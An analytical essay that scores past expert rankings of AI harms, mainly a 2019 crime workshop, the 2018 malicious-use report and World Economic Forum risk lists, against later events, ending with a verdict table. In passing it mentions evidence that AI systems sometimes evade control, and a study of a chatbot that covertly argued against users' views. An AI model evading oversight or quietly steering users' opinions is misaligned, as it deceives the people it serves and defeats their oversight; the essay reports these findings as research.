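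Nine crimes on the list are hard to score. Bias exploitation was already widespread in 2019, so its ranking doesn't test foresight. The other eight, including burglar bots, attack drones and market bombing, would not normally appear in reports on internet fraud, so their absence from those reports is weak evidence that they did not happen.

The result depends on how these gaps are treated. Four of the six top-ranked crimes have happened at least in part, as have all five of the lower-ranked crimes that can be scored, which makes the ranking look worse than random. But crimes without a record are probably rarer. If the eight unscored crimes have not happened, then 5 of the 13 lower-ranked crimes have (38 percent), compared with 67 percent of the top-ranked ones. With so few crimes, that difference could be due to chance.

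### Other exercises from before 2022

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published in February 2018, looked about five years ahead. It described scenarios in digital, physical and political security without ranking them, including automated personalised phishing, fake video of politicians, and terrorists using drones or autonomous vehicles to deliver explosives or cause crashes. The phishing scenario had come true only partly, at best, by February 2023, when ChatGPT was less than three months old and the tools that made personalised phishing cheap had only just reached the public. It looks much more accurate now. The vehicle scenario did not come true within the five years, but the London workshop's version still could. The workshop's organisers had read the 2018 report, so the two warnings about vehicles are not independent.

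A 2019 literature review, *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, suggested that AI might fuel "crime-as-a-service", in which specialists sell tools and skills to other criminals on the dark web. This has held up fairly well. Europol describes a large market in such services, including ransomware platforms that attract customers with AI features. But that market existed before 2019, as the review noted, so only AI's role in it was a prediction.

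Some expert exercises can't be scored against later events because they produced sensible recommendations instead of predictions. In July 2018, for example, INTERPOL and a United Nations crime research institute held a workshop in Singapore on AI and policing. According to *Cybercrime and Artificial Intelligence*, its main findings were that police forces lacked expertise and that countries needed to coordinate better.

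The 2021 survey of existential-risk scenarios by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett also cannot be scored, but for a different reason. They asked researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely various causes were, such as war, misuse or AI systems that seek influence. The answers apply only if such a catastrophe has happened. Evidence that AI systems sometimes evade control may make one scenario more plausible, but it cannot confirm the ranking.

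The World Economic Forum's 2022 warning about "adverse tech advances" covers the period to 2032, but it is too broad to be proven wrong, since some technology will surely do harm by then. The World Economic Forum ranked cyber insecurity 7th among risks over a two-year horizon. Cybercrime did a lot of damage in those two years, as it had before, but nobody can say whether it was the seventh-worst risk without measuring the others.

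### Misinformation in first place

Misinformation was not among the Forum's top ten two-year risks in 2022, but it ranked first in the January 2024 edition. The 2024 ranking is one of the few whose forecast period has ended, as it covered the two years to January 2026.

The Forum tied its warning to the elections of 2024 and 2025, in which close to three billion people were due to vote. It feared that false information would undermine the legitimacy of new governments and lead to unrest. Much of the later debate was about the narrower question of whether AI fakes changed how people voted, and the evidence on that is mostly reassuring. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably altered the result of the 2024 US presidential election, but attributed this to a lack of data on how voters respond. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, of Princeton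 University, examined 78 political uses of AI in that year's elections and found that half involved no intent to deceive. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

The Forum's broader claim held up better in at least one country. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated online campaign for the leading candidate. This is close to what the Forum described, regardless of how much AI contributed.

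Two experiments published in 2026 suggest why large effects on votes have been hard to find. In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported a study of 3,160 people who used a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. AI can therefore change minds when people talk with it, but most people don't come across fake videos that way. Neither experiment directly tests the 2024 ranking, because the arguments did not have to be false and the models were newer.

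Even if misinformation did serious damage, it is hard to defend as the most severe risk of those two years. The war in Ukraine killed tens of thousands of people in that time, and the same list ranked war between states fifth. Misinformation arguably deserves some of the blame for wars and polarisation, but if those harms count, its score depends on how much of the harm from other risks is attributed to it. The 272-expert study had the same problem. The ranking is best judged partly right, since the harm was real but the evidence does not support first place. The Forum's respondents have since moved misinformation to second.

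### Harms that the lists missed

The clearest omission is sexual abuse material made with AI. None of the workshop's 20 crimes covers it, nor do the scenarios in the 2018 report. Under "evading AI detection", the delegates considered criminals who alter pornographic material to get past automatic filters, but not criminals who generate it. By 2025, AI had significantly increased the amount of child sexual abuse material online, according to Europol (Fortune). One man ran a subscription service for such images with customers in 29 countries, and the police action against it identified 273 suspects (Europol). The images also make it harder for investigators to find real victims.

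The workshop also left out fake sexual images of adults, though it ranked deepfakes first. In September 2019, seven months later, the company Deeptrace reported that 96 percent of the deepfake videos it had found online were pornographic. The delegates tended to rate crimes against single victims below crimes against society, which may be why their examples of impersonation were about fraud and politics. An abuser can now make fake sexual images of any number of people, so the distinction between the two kinds of crime was less clear than it seemed.

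The lists left out some harms because each exercise had its own subject. Panelists in the 272-expert study mentioned suicides after long conversations with chatbots, but a workshop on crime and a report on malicious use had no reason to consider products that accidentally harm their own users. The Forum's "adverse tech advances" would cover such harms, but only because that label covers almost everything.

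The workshop also left out violence by people who fear or hate AI. It considered AI as a tool of crime, a target and a setting for fraud, but not as a motive for attacking people. By October 2026 there had been enough incidents of anti-AI violence for McCabe (2026) to examine the record in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* It is debatable whether such violence belongs on a list of AI risks, since it can happen without the AI systems doing anything wrong.

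### The scores

| Exercise and harm | Rank | Verdict | Among the worst? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, 2019: audio and video impersonation | First | Borne out | Plausible, but losses by technique are unknown |
| Tailored phishing | High | Borne out | Unclear, since victims seldom know that AI was involved |
| Large-scale blackmail | High | Partly | Common, with small recorded losses |
| AI-written fake news | High | Partly | No measured effect on votes |
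| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Not so far | No |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | Not so far | No |
| Snake oil | Medium | Borne out | Unclear |
| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | Partly | Possibly, and rising |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Partly | Money is a poor measure |
| AI-written fake reviews | Low | Borne out | Probably not |
| Forgery | Last | Partly | Probably not |
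| Malicious-use report, 2018: personalised phishing within five years | Unranked | Partly | Not by the deadline |
| Forum, 2024: misinformation over two years | First | Partly | Probably not the worst |
| AI-made child sexual abuse material | Not listed | Missed | Yes |
| Fake sexual images of adults | Not listed | Missed | Yes, for the victims |
| Anti-AI violence | Not listed | Missed | Too early to tell |

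Some of these verdicts would change if the categories were read more strictly or more loosely. The public record supports only "partly" for "tailored phishing" if the term requires proof that AI used a victim's personal details. "Large-scale blackmail" might deserve "borne out" if it includes any use of faked images.

### How few rankings can be scored

Only the 2019 workshop ranked specific AI harms long enough ago to check, and nine of its 20 crimes lack a usable record. The ranking by Saeri and colleagues runs to 2030. One scored ranking cannot show whether expert panels in general are good at ranking AI harms, or whether some methods work better than others. The workshop was also not a Delphi study, because its delegates discussed the crimes face to face.

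Expert judgments about rare and extreme harms are the hardest to check. Suppose a panel gives a hazard a 50 percent chance of occurring within 15 years, and the danger is the same every year. The chance that nothing happens in the first eight years is about 69 percent. For a hazard with a 10 percent chance, it is about 95 percent. The absence of a driverless attack since 2019 is therefore only weak evidence against the delegates, and the absence of an AI catastrophe is even weaker evidence against panels that consider one unlikely. Panels can learn fairly quickly whether they were right about fraud, because the police receive thousands of complaints a year, but their record on fraud is poor evidence of how well they judge a disaster that might happen once.
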